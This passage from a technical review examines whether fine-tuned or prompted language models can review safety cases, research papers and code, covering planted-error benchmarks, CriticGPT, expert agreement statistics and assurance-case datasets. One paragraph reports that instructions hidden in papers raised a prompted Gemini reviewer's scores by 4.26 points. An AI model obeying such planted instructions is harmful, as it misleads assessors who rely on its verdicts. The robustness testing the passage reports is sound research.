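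Training a model on easy distractors may not prepare it for hard ones. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025), replacing some of the retrieved documents with random ones during training made models more robust to random documents at test time, but not necessarily to other problems, such as a search without a reranker. The training also did not reliably make them more robust in new domains.

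A harder training set would use distractors chosen to mislead. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) filled its training prompts with the irrelevant passages it found most likely to distract a model. For DRAFT, such passages might be test reports for the wrong version or plans for tests not yet run.

An expert would need to check such chunks. When Deußer and colleagues trained their search model to reject passages that closely resembled the right one, its results got worse. They explain that these passages were often valid answers too. If a safety dataset also marked valid passages as wrong, the model would learn to ignore good evidence.

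### Prompts with no evidence in them

Every training prompt in DRAFT contained at least one project chunk that GPT-4o had matched to the question. Bolton and colleagues say they did this because an assessor normally needs at least one source document to answer a compliance question, and because Zhang and colleagues had found only small and irregular gains from leaving the relevant document out.

They were right not to copy RAFT's version of these prompts, because it would have trained the model to report evidence that nobody had supplied.

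The target answer could instead be that none of the passages contains the required evidence. Deußer and colleagues did roughly this. In 30% of their training prompts, all the passages were distractors. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and had to state explicitly when the documents did not settle the question.

Without such examples, a model may learn that the prompt always contains something worth quoting. In the pump example, a search for tests with old batteries might return only four chunks about alarms. A model trained on DRAFT's prompts has learned to find the relevant chunks and base its answer on them, but it has never seen a case in which it should reject all four. It may have seen some negative verdicts, because GPT-4o had to choose a question for every chunk, even if none fitted well. Bolton and colleagues do not report how many there were.

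*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) makes the same point about question answering in general, that training only on prompts with enough evidence does not teach a model when to withhold an answer. It proposes training the model on the same question with increasing amounts of evidence. DRAFT's groups of up to four chunks would suit this method well. An assessor could remove one chunk at a time and note when "complies" is no longer justified. The resulting labels would also be useful for argument review.

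Training a model to answer only from retrieved documents can lower its accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026), which tests whether models know when to decline a question, includes two models trained this way. Their accuracy on answers fell from 49.1% to 22.7% and from 57.9% to 24.5%. Part of the fall is intended, because the test also accepts answers from memory, which these models had learned to avoid, as a safety assessor would want. But a model that reports missing evidence too often adds to the false alarms that failed searches already cause, so a test should count both unsupported answers and false reports of missing evidence.

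Deußer and colleagues' results do not show whether their 30% of prompts had the intended effect. Their score measures how well an answer agrees with the retrieved passages and covers the obligations in them. Without seeing any passages, Qwen2.5-7B misstated obligations and cited nothing, yet it scored 0.657, compared with 0.668 with retrieval.

### A stronger model as the teacher

GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on answers from GPT-4o, the larger model in the same family. The gain of 0.48 therefore mostly measures how well a small model can learn to answer like a larger one. Bolton and colleagues did not run GPT-4o itself on the test questions, which would have been an obvious comparison. If it had scored 7.5 without fine-tuning, an organisation that could afford it would have had little reason to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini.

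GPT-4o-mini could still learn to ignore distractors better than its teacher, GPT-4o, because GPT-4o wrote its answers from relevant chunks alone, while GPT-4o-mini was trained to give the same answers with distractors in the prompt. However, the assessors had checked only a tenth of the answers, and these were its only source of human judgement on whether the evidence is good enough.

Assessors already record such judgements. Under EN 50716, they write a Software Assessment Report with a final judgement and a list of nonconformities, such as insufficient test coverage or requirements that nobody can trace to the design. Pairing these findings with the documents behind them would produce labelled reviews that reflect the assessor's own threshold for what counts as enough. This would take more work than generating answers with GPT-4o, because a finding may rest on an interview or a test that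 the assessor watched. A model that sees only the documents could not learn how the assessor reached such a finding.

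## Fine-tuning on past reviews of papers and code

Railway assessors' reports are mostly confidential, so nobody has thousands of them to train on. Reviews of scientific papers and software are much easier to get, because some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews and open-source projects keep programmers' comments on each other's code. Models trained on these reviews are the best available indication of what a model can learn from labelled reviews.

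### Matching the reviewers' scores

For *OpenReviewer*, Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. They kept the 79,000 reviews whose reviewers had reported high confidence and used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B to write a review from the text of a paper.

They then compared OpenReviewer with prompted general models on 400 newer papers. OpenReviewer's overall score matched that of at least one human reviewer for 55.5% of the papers, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o, the best of the general models. The general models scored papers too high, with averages between 6.9 and 8.1 out of 10, while OpenReviewer and the human reviewers both averaged 5.4. On average, OpenReviewer's score differed from a paper's average human score by 0.96 points, and GPT-4o's by 2.34.

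The average error of 0.96 points is weak evidence that the model can score papers, because a program that gave every paper 5.4 without reading it would probably do about as well. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they roughly follow a bell curve, that program's average error would be about 1.2 × √(2/π) = 0.96 points. The comparison of review texts is also weak evidence, because GPT-4o judged only which of two reviews was closer to the human ones. Idahl and Ahmadi acknowledge that they treat similarity to human reviews as a measure of quality, and that this may not always be right.

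*DeepReview* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used fewer papers (13,378) but did more to prepare each one. Language models searched for related work, combined the human reviews with the authors' replies, and checked each criticism against the paper. DeepReviewer, a separate model with 14 billion weights, learned to write out these steps before giving its verdict.

Its scores for ICLR 2024 papers were also much closer to the human scores, with a mean squared error of 1.31, compared with 4.16 for a prompted DeepSeek-R1. But it was only a little better at ranking the papers. Its rank correlation with the human scores (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.36, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. Much of the difference in error therefore seems to come from how the models use the scale, which simple rescaling could correct.

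Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking rated DeepReviewer's written reviews above those of a prompted OpenAI o1 in 88% of cases. On technical accuracy alone, it rated DeepReviewer higher in 25% of cases and o1 higher in 12%, and rated the rest as ties. The same Gemini model had also written parts of DeepReviewer's training data, so its ratings may have been biased toward its own style.

DeepReviewer's one clear advantage was that its average score rose by only 0.31 points when Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in the papers to manipulate the reviewer, while a prompted Gemini's rose by 4.26. This matters wherever a document's author wants a favourable verdict, although a model that usually scores near the average may change its scores little for that reason alone.

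### Finding planted errors

None of these comparisons shows whether the models find real flaws. A more direct test is to put a known error into a paper and check whether the review changes.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested automatic reviewers on 133 accepted papers. A language model edited each paper to break its logic, for example by weakening a result until it no longer supported the conclusion. Other copies received harmless edits, such as British spellings. For every system tested, including the fine-tuned DeepReviewer and Reviewer2, the broken logic had no significantly greater effect than the harmless edits on the score, the tone or the number of comments about soundness. DeepReviewer's reviews of the original and the harmlessly edited paper shared only about 27% of their points on average.

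In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) counted how often reviews of 115 of the edited papers listed the planted error among the weaknesses. They retrained the earlier fine-tuned systems from the same 8-billion-weight model on the same 4,011 papers to compare training methods fairly. In the table, a score match of 1 means perfect agreement with the average human score.

| System | Size | Training | Score match | Planted errors found |
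|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentReview | 397 billion | none, prompted | 0.78 | 15% |
| TreeReview | 397 billion | none, prompted | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397 billion | none, prompted | 0.83 | 21% |
| CycleReviewer | 8 billion | imitation | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 8 billion | imitation | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | 8 billion | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 8 billion | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.88 | 27% |

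The two systems trained only by imitation matched human scores slightly better than the prompted ones but found far fewer errors. They were also about 50 times smaller, which probably explains some of the difference. Size can't explain all of it, because ReviewRL is just as small and found 17% of the errors.

ReviewRL and ProReviewer had a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model writes reviews and learns to produce more like the ones that score well. Reviews scored higher for agreeing with human ratings, for technical depth, and for tying criticism to specific passages. ProReviewer also logs the paper's claims as it reads, marks each one as supported, weak or invalid, and must cite log entries for every criticism. It still missed nearly three quarters of the errors, including some it had recorded in its log but left out of the review.

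Imitating past reviews did worse in the most recent test. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning. OpenReviewer found two of the 177 errors in astrophysics and three of the 180 in machine learning, the field it was trained for. Given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60% and 64%, respectively.

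This compares a small model from 2024 with one of the strongest of 2026, and nobody tested the original Llama model to see what fine-tuning had changed. General models also varied widely. With the same sentence as its instructions, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12% and 11% of the errors. With 978 lines of instructions, it found 37% and 51% without needing any labelled reviews.

One result favours a fine-tuned system. *PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) pooled the flaws that human reviewers and automated systems had reported in 600 papers, after a language model had removed the invalid ones. Human reviewers found 31% of the critical flaws in the pool and Reviewer2 found 64%. Phan and colleagues class Reviewer2 as a prompted system, but *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes it as a pair of fine-tuned models. Reviewer2's lead is hard to interpret because the pool includes its own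 findings, so a system that raises many valid points automatically gets a high share. The other three fine-tuned systems found between 20% and 35%.

### What a model learns when reviewers miss flaws

A model trained on past reviews also learns from what the reviewers overlooked. Suppose 100 training documents each contain one serious flaw, and the reviewers catch 60 of the flaws. The other 40 documents enter the training set with reviews that treat them as sound.

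The effect depends on why the reviewers missed those 40. If they were just tired or rushed, they might catch each kind of flaw six times out of ten. A model could then learn that reviewers usually comment on that kind of flaw. If it always gave the more likely verdict, it would flag every case it recognised and could do better than the reviewers.

But suppose the reviewers always catch 60 familiar kinds of flaw and never catch the other 40. In the infusion pump case, perhaps none of them ever asks how old the test batteries were. The training data then consistently teaches the model not to flag those 40, and more reviews from the same people will not help. Adding reviewers with the same blind spots will not help either, because together they would still catch only 60%. Three reviewers who each caught 60% of flaws independently would together catch 1 − 0.4³ = 94%.

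Reviewers' blind spots also distort the evaluation. Suppose two models review 100 new documents, again with one flaw each, and human reviewers caught 60 of the flaws. The first model finds the same 60. The second finds 50 of those and 30 that the reviewers missed. Scored against the human reviews, the first model does better, even though the second found 80 flaws in total.

| Model | Flaws found | Share of the reviewers' findings matched | Correct findings counted as false alarms |
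|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 60 | 100% | 0 |
| Independent checker | 80 | 83% | 30 |

If the human reviews are the answer key, the imitator wins easily, even though it misses twice as many flaws.

Real reviewers' decisions probably suffer from both chance and shared blind spots. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS suggesting that up to 23% of acceptance decisions may depend on which reviewers a paper gets, so chance matters. Shared blind spots are harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found some in models by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In all seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If the manufacturer had left the age of the pump's test batteries out of the report,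 that would be an omission too.

### Code reviewers

Yongda Yu and colleagues presented Carllm, a fine-tuned code reviewer, in 2024. The Yu and colleagues who adapted its scheme for their safety-case prompts are a different group. Carllm detects an issue, locates it, explains it and suggests a fix. The last three steps are about reporting the flaw well, not finding it. In the tests on assurance cases, written instructions alone produced most of the improvement in reporting.

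Newer comparisons of fine-tuned and prompted code reviewers often measure similarity to human comments, as in paper review. *Prompting and Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Automated Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) reports BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a comment shares with the one a human wrote. A prompted GPT-3.5 scored about 90% higher than an earlier specialised model, while fine-tuned versions of Code Llama and Llama 3.1 and a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro scored between 25% and 83% higher.

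GPT-3.5's prompt contained worked examples and a map of which functions call which others. Supplying such context is similar to retrieval, so the result is weak evidence that the right context can match fine-tuning. It is weak mainly because the measure is based on shared words. "This fails if the list is empty" would score well against "This works if the list is empty", and a reviewer who points out a different, more serious bug would score close to zero.

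Prompted code reviewers also have serious faults. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that they often rejected correct programs and accepted faulty ones, and that their explanations did not always justify their verdicts. Collections of real bugs could test both kinds of reviewer better, but *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) points out that the best-known collections were designed for software testing rather than review.

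### CriticGPT: training on bugs with known answers

OpenAI tried training a reviewer without relying on what past reviewers noticed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid programmers to put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs from being too easy, the programmers also checked that an existing model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

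The same programmers then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that the reward model rated highly. CriticGPT therefore did not have to imitate anyone's review. Rating was also easier than reviewing, because telling whether a critique mentions a known bug takes far less skill than finding the bug.

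CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced programmers, even though the programmers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural errors. A prompted ChatGPT also beat the programmers, so part of this success came from the underlying model. From a rough extrapolation, the researchers estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to match CriticGPT on inserted bugs.

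CriticGPT's main drawback was that it invented bugs. It reported fewer imaginary or trivial problems than ChatGPT did, but many more than people did. Versions that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, so the researchers added a search step with an adjustable preference for longer critiques. After programmers edited CriticGPT's critiques, they were about as thorough as before and contained fewer invented problems.

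Results on natural bugs were more mixed. Without the search step, CriticGPT could be less thorough than the production version of ChatGPT, which had received much more training. It caught a larger share of bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, and a larger share of the bugs it reported were real. Models trained without inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters agreed less without a known bug to check against, which made the reward model worse.

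They also ran CriticGPT, again without the search step, on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two samples differ because the first contains only answers that CriticGPT had criticized. Still, the first sample provides examples of missed flaws that a model trained to imitate human reviewers would learn to accept.

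Researchers have since used planted errors widely to test models and less often to train them. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them for training, with 10 to 20 errors planted in each copy of 220 machine-learning papers. Small models were trained to identify each error's type and location and explain it, then reinforcement learning rewarded precise and concise findings. The paper describes the results as competitive. But when Zubeldia and colleagues tested a detector from this project on their own planted errors, it found only 2% to 3% of them. Differences in the kinds and number of errors may explain this, but the result suggests that skill at finding one set of planted errors may not carry over to another.

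### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planting flaws in documents could supply labels where real reviews are scarce. An expert starts with a sound document, breaks one step of its reasoning and records what is now wrong. The expert's explanation becomes the training target, and the model's answer can be checked against the location of the flaw. *SciReview* uses this approach for testing, with specialists who plant plausible conceptual errors in research texts and explain why they are errors. Using a language model to plant the flaws would be cheaper.

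The result depends heavily on which model plants the errors. *FLAWS* (2025) used two models to insert errors that would invalidate a paper's claims, then filtered out the easy ones. After the first filter, 84% of the errors from Gemini 2.5 Pro remained, but only 19% of those from GPT-5. Tu and colleagues found that models detected an average of 62% of the errors written by GPT-5 and 43% of those written by Grok-4. Models also tended to be more precise on errors they had written themselves, so using the same model to plant and find errors could overstate its performance.

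A planted error is usually a local change, which tends to leave a contradiction elsewhere in the document. If an editor changes a number in a table, the old number may still be in the summary. A natural error is often consistent with the rest of the document, because the author believed it while writing. A model trained on planted errors may learn to spot mismatches but not to question an assumption that fits everything else in the document.

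A model trained on documents with inserted errors may learn to recognise the editing rather than the errors. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but larger ones did better. One precaution would be to train the model to accept documents with harmless edits, which Dycke and Gurevych included in their test. The training set also needs untouched documents, or the model may learn that every document has something wrong with it.

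Natural errors are also an imperfect standard, because researchers can only collect the ones somebody has noticed. The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were easier for people to find than the inserted ones, and less severe on average. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a harder collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model scored much above 21% on it, but the paper appeared in 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

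Planted errors also don't show whether a model's other findings are correct. A reported problem that nobody planted may be a mistake by the model or a real flaw in the original. *To Err Is Human* (2025) plants 90 errors to measure how many its checker catches, and also has people verify the problems the checker reports in unaltered papers. A test for a model trained on planted flaws would need both kinds of check. Dycke and Gurevych argue that a system that fails on planted flaws will also fail on real ones, but that one that succeeds still has to be tested on real papers.

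### Retrieval in paper review

Few studies of paper review test retrieval, and none of those above compares it with fine-tuning on the same model. DeepReviewer searches the literature in its most thorough mode, where its rank correlation with human scores is 0.355, compared with 0.326 in its fastest mode. But the thorough mode also writes nearly five times as much text, so the gain may come from longer reasoning. *PeerCheck* (2026) tested revised prompts with and without retrieval, but judged the reviews by how much they resembled human ones and how well they evaded detectors of machine-written text.

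Zubeldia and colleagues offer better evidence. Some of the errors they planted misrepresented a cited paper, for example by reversing its conclusion. Their own system, Skepthical, must fetch and read the cited papers before judging such claims. It found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, could have fetched the same papers but never did, which supports the earlier suggestion to make searches compulsory.

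In machine learning, the advantage disappeared. Skepthical found 53% of the citation errors, and the best systems without required retrieval found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models' training covered that literature well enough for them to detect many of the errors without looking anything up.

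## Training on safety cases and on expert ratings of objections

Few groups have trained models on safety-case data. Because public reviews of safety cases are so rare, these groups had to train on experts' ratings of individual objections (one group), or on the links between the elements of a case or safety cases written by a larger model (the others).

### Rating 171 machine-written objections

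Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, collected 171 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for two industrial assurance cases. One case, with 317 elements, is for a car's adaptive cruise control. The other, with 506 elements, is for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage by its own beam.

Each defeater has three parts: what is wrong, where in the case the problem lies, and why it matters. Experts scored each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. For example, one defeater was that the effectiveness of the cruise control's "black box" radar and machine-learning system is uncertain. Experts gave it 1 for "what" because the doubt was vague, 0 for "where" because it named no particular claim, and 2 for "why" because it explained that engineers may be unable to predict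 or prevent the failures of a system they have not analysed.

These scores measure how specific an objection is, not whether it is correct. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk on the same work, reported that about 52% of the defeaters were concrete in all three parts. The developers of the two cases confirmed only 25% as reasonable doubts or errors. These confirmations are more valuable than the specificity scores as labels for fine-tuning a reviewer, since Yu and colleagues had already made prompted models' objections specific with a page of instructions.

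The confirmations may not be fully independent, because five of the seven co-authors also helped write *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025), the paper about the collider's case.

Viger argued that an invented defeater does limited harm, because it creates false doubt rather than false confidence. That is reasonable for engineers who want ideas while they write a case. In a user study, eight practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their own cases. But an assessor has to spend time on every false doubt. By Sturm and colleagues' break-even rule, if 25% of objections are right, checking one must take less than a quarter of the time needed to review the same point unaided. (The rule ignores the value of problems that the assessor would never have found alone.)

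### How often the experts agreed

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used the scores of two experts and calculated kappa, the measure of agreement corrected for chance:

| Case | What | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.38 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Collider | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

In both cases, the experts agreed most about where an objection applied and least about whether its reasoning was good. This is discouraging because rating the reasoning is the part that most resembles argument review.

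The two experts distributed their "why" scores for the 75 cruise-control defeaters as follows:

| Score | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 |

They gave the same score to 42 defeaters, so the observed agreement is 42/75 = 0.56. The agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² = 3207 / 5625 ≈ 0.57

That amounts to 42.76 of the 75 defeaters. In these units,

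κ = (42 − 42.76) / (75 − 42.76) = −0.024

Kappa can be low even when raters mostly agree, if nearly all scores are alike. Suppose two experts each give a 2 to 95 of 100 defeaters and a 1 to the other five, but no defeater gets a 1 from both. They agree on 90 defeaters, but would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance, so kappa is about −0.05. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar examples. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem tends to appear once one outcome makes up more than 60% of the ratings, and 70% of these "why" scores are 2s. It recommends AC1, a statistic less sensitive to this imbalance, which is about 0.44 on these scores, or roughly 0.25 if the rarely used 0 is merged with 1.

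The experts' agreement was poor even without correction, though. They agreed with each other only 42 times, whereas rating every defeater a 2 would have matched the first expert 55 times and the second 50 times.

This disagreement limits both what a model can learn from the scores and how well the scores can test it. A model that perfectly reproduced the first expert's "why" scores would match the second expert on only 56% of them. Training on both experts' scores would give the model contradictory targets for 33 of the 75 defeaters. Collecting more scores from the same two experts would not resolve these contradictions.

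Finding out why they disagree would be more useful. They may have drawn the line between "generic" and "specific" in different places, which clearer instructions could fix. They may also have had different beliefs about the system. In the infusion pump example, one expert might take the objection about old batteries seriously because wards keep pumps for years, while another assumes that the hospital replaces the batteries annually. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumptions and severity, and describes this as especially important when someone dismisses a defeater. With the assumption about batteries on record, somebody could resolve the disagreement by looking up the hospital's maintenance schedule.

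Experts also disagree about whole cases. Pairs of reviewers checked three industrial safety cases for fallacies and found some in all three, but the two reviewers of each case differed considerably in what they flagged.

### A classifier trained on the scores

Rohlinger and colleagues wanted an automatic rater that would be more consistent than people. They used BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to turn each defeater's text into a list of 768 numbers. They then tried two simple classifiers to predict the score from those numbers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates the classes.

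A second classifier combined the first one's probabilities with four features that describe how the defeater relates to the argument graph:

- whether it names an element that exists in the case;
- how similar its text is to that element;
- how similar it is to the whole path from the top goal down to that element;
- how similar it is, on average, to all the elements in the case.

BERT's own weights stayed fixed, so this is not fine-tuning in the usual sense. The classifiers predicted only the "what" and "why" scores. A program determined the "where" score by searching the text for element labels.

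The training data were 32 defeaters for the cruise control and 42 for the collider, plus a few synthetic examples of rare scores. The two experts agreed on the "what" and "why" scores of all but three of the 74 defeaters, and those three were added for balance. The test data were disputed defeaters, 42 for the cruise control and 50 for the collider. Rohlinger and colleagues preferred the version with support vector machines at both stages, which had an average F1 of 0.84. F1 combines precision (the share of predictions of a given score that are right) with recall (the share of true instances of that score that the classifier finds), and its maximum is 1.

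The two experts disagreed, yet the combined scores are far higher than the scores against each expert separately, so a prediction apparently counted as correct if it matched either of them. Nearly all the disputes were between a 1 and a 2, where any answer except 0 would count as correct. The published figures for the cruise control's "why" imply that the experts disagreed on 31 of the 42 test defeaters and both gave a 2 to nine of the others. A classifier that always answered 2 would therefore match at least one expert on 40 of the 42.

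The simplest classifier in the comparison, logistic regression on the text alone, seems to have done exactly that. Its weighted precision is always the square of its recall, to within rounding, which is what happens when a classifier gives the same answer every time. Here are the F1 scores:

| Classifier | Cruise control, what | Cruise control, why | Collider, what | Collider, why | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
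| Logistic regression, apparently always answering 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Support vector machines at both stages | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The average of 0.84 is therefore almost no better than a constant answer would achieve. When compared with one expert at a time, the preferred classifier agreed with the expert 56% of the time on average, and the constant answer agreed 62% of the time. Of the preferred classifier's 184 test predictions, 169 were 2.

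The model seems to have learned something only on the cruise control's "what" task, where its kappa with each expert was 0.34. On the other three tasks, its kappa with either expert was between −0.09 and 0.10.

Rohlinger and colleagues also report that their method improved agreement by about 40%. They compared the classifier's kappa with the experts' kappa on the disputed defeaters, which was as low as −0.50 for the cruise control's "why". But these defeaters were selected because the experts disagreed about them, so the experts' kappa was bound to be low. A rater who always answers 2 has a kappa of 0 with everybody, which would count as an even larger improvement by this comparison.

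Agreed examples have more reliable labels, but training only on them removed most of the examples of mediocre reasoning. The first expert gave 19 cruise-control defeaters a "why" score of 1, and only about four of these were left after the disputed ones went into the test set. About 28 of the 33 defeaters left for training had a score of 2, so a classifier could match most of the training scores by always answering 2. A fine-tuned reviewer could have the same problem if its developers kept only the verdicts on which all their experts agreed. Its training data would include clear passes and obvious failures but few of the borderline cases in which an assessor most needs help.

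A better test would have held back some agreed defeaters, for which there is a meaningful right answer, and reported the disputed ones separately. Rohlinger and colleagues also trained and tested on each system separately. Training a classifier on the cruise control and testing it on the collider, or the reverse, would have been an easy way to measure transfer between two safety cases.

### Learning the links in an argument

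Another approach takes its labels from the safety cases themselves. A case's author has already decided which elements support which, so every link in the diagram can serve as a training example. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) trained language models this way, on pairs of statements where one should follow from the other. It lists the lack of assurance-case data among the problems it had to address.

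The same two researchers then assembled a public dataset in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026). It contains 46 assurance cases written by people and 217 written by GPT-4o, all collected from earlier studies. The GPT-4o cases originally had no links, so GPT-4o added them.

The main task was to predict whether a link exists between two elements. Most of the models were graph neural networks, which combine the embedding of each element with those of its neighbours. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model rates a real link above a false one. Random guessing would score 0.5. People wrote all the test cases.

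| Model | Trained on human cases | Trained on GPT-4o's cases | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted with examples from the training set | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| GCN | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| GAT | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| UniGraph | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

All four graph models did much worse when trained on cases written by GPT-4o than on human-written ones, and two did no better than guessing. Adding 106 machine-written cases to the 30 human ones made three of the four models worse. The fourth, UniGraph, gained about 0.01, which is less than the variation between its training runs, although its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.77. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that mixing the two kinds of case substantially boosts performance, but this is true mainly in comparison with training on machine-written cases alone.

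UniGraph was also the only graph model whose training changed the weights of the language model that reads the text. When Ikhwantri and Marijan removed its graph layer and kept the language model fixed, its score fell from 0.86 to 0.68. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the lack of fine-tuning.

The paper states that the models generalise well across domains. But its experiments varied only whether a person or GPT-4o wrote the training cases, and none held out a whole domain for testing. Of the 46 human-written cases, 39 come from one set about drones, each covering a single requirement. Several of the 11 human-written test cases probably closely resemble the training data.

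A second task was to distinguish human-written cases from machine-written ones, and the best models made only two mistakes in 72. A model could do well just by recognising the format, because all of GPT-4o's cases use GSN, while most of the human ones are drone cases in a different tree format. Ikhwantri and Marijan also warn that the models may be detecting traces of the prompt that generated the links.

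Neither task requires judging whether the evidence is enough. In the toy pump case, the link from the battery tests to G2 would count as correct because the author drew it, even if every battery tested was new. The negative examples are pairs of elements that the author did not connect, and in most pairs the two elements have little to do with each other. A model trained this way could detect evidence attached to the wrong claim, which would help with well-formedness checks, but it would not learn to detect evidence that is on the right topic but too weak.

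### A model fine-tuned to write safety cases

*Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments* (Zambou Zambou, 2025), a master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center, describes a model fine-tuned to write safety cases. Zambou Zambou found no suitable training data and so generated it. ChatGPT listed 1,000 names of safety-critical systems. For each name, Llama 3.1 405B generated a system description and a safety analysis, then a GSN safety case based on them. Zambou Zambou fine-tuned the much smaller Llama 3 8B on these examples with a memory-saving version of LoRA.

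The test used three subsystems of U-Shift, the centre's self-driving vehicle with exchangeable passenger and cargo capsules. ChatGPT wrote a safety analysis of each subsystem from the project's documents, and the fine-tuned model turned it into a safety case. Zambou Zambou then checked five things in each case, including whether it had a suitable top goal and whether it covered the hazards. The cases passed 12 of the 15 checks, partially passed one and failed two. All three shortfalls occurred because the case did not name the safety standards listed in its input.

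Some of the passes look generous. The analysis of the communication system listed five hazards, but the generated case had only three goals to address them, and only three goals for four subsystems. A reviewer would want to know whether the model had combined some of the hazards or left them out, since a missing hazard is among the most serious faults a safety case can have.

Zambou Zambou did not run the original Llama 3 8B on the same inputs, so the effect of fine-tuning is unknown. The checks showed only that the expected elements were present. One required element was a solution for each hazard, which the model supplied by naming a document as evidence, whether or not that document existed. The thesis does say that qualified safety experts must review everything the model produces.

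### Training data for a reviewer

These projects all published data that others can use:

| Data | Amount | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the cruise-control and collider cases | 171 | Scores for the three parts of each objection |
| Assurance cases as graphs | 46 by people, 217 by GPT-4o | None beyond the authors' own links |
| Invented safety analyses, each with a safety case | About 1,000 | None |

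The largest dataset contains no human judgement, and the only one with experts' scores covers two systems. The training answers for Bolton and colleagues' railway assessor also contain some expert judgement, but GPT-4o drafted them and they concern compliance checks.

No public collection pairs full safety cases with full expert reviews. A useful entry would contain the case, the documents it cites, every finding with its reason and severity, the author's reply, and the final decision. Objections that the reviewer considered and dropped would also help, because a model needs examples of doubts that are not worth raising. Ikhwantri and Marijan attribute the shortage of public human-written cases to the sensitivity of the data, and a review that lists a product's weaknesses is even more sensitive.

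Commissioning new reviews would be expensive. Barrett and colleagues' review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a rare public example, took about four person-months. At that rate, 100 reviews would take one person more than 33 years. A training set could instead use shorter reviews of parts of a case, or planted flaws, but it would then contain few examples of how an expert weighs one weakness against the rest of the argument.

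Everyday engineering work could supply labels more cheaply. Critical Systems Labs, whose staff took part in the defeater study, has built defeater generation into Socrates, its tool for writing assurance cases. Such a tool could collect labels by recording which objections engineers accept or reject, and why. But the engineers would be judging objections to their own work, and a model trained on their decisions could learn to dismiss the same doubts they do. An independent assessor would therefore have to recheck at least a sample of the rejections.

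## Whether the gains carry over to safety cases

Anyone fine-tuning a model to review safety cases today has to train it mostly on other material, such as compliance questions, reviews of papers, or code with planted bugs. That only makes sense if the skills it learns from this material carry over to safety cases.

### Doubts that all reviewers raise

Reviewers of very different documents often raise the same doubts. A reviewer of a pump's safety case might object that the pump was tested only with new batteries, and a reviewer of a computer vision paper might object that the method was evaluated only on clean images. In both cases the results are correct but come from easier conditions than the claim covers. A model trained on thousands of reviews of machine-learning papers has seen the second objection in many wordings, so it may need only a little knowledge of batteries to raise the first.

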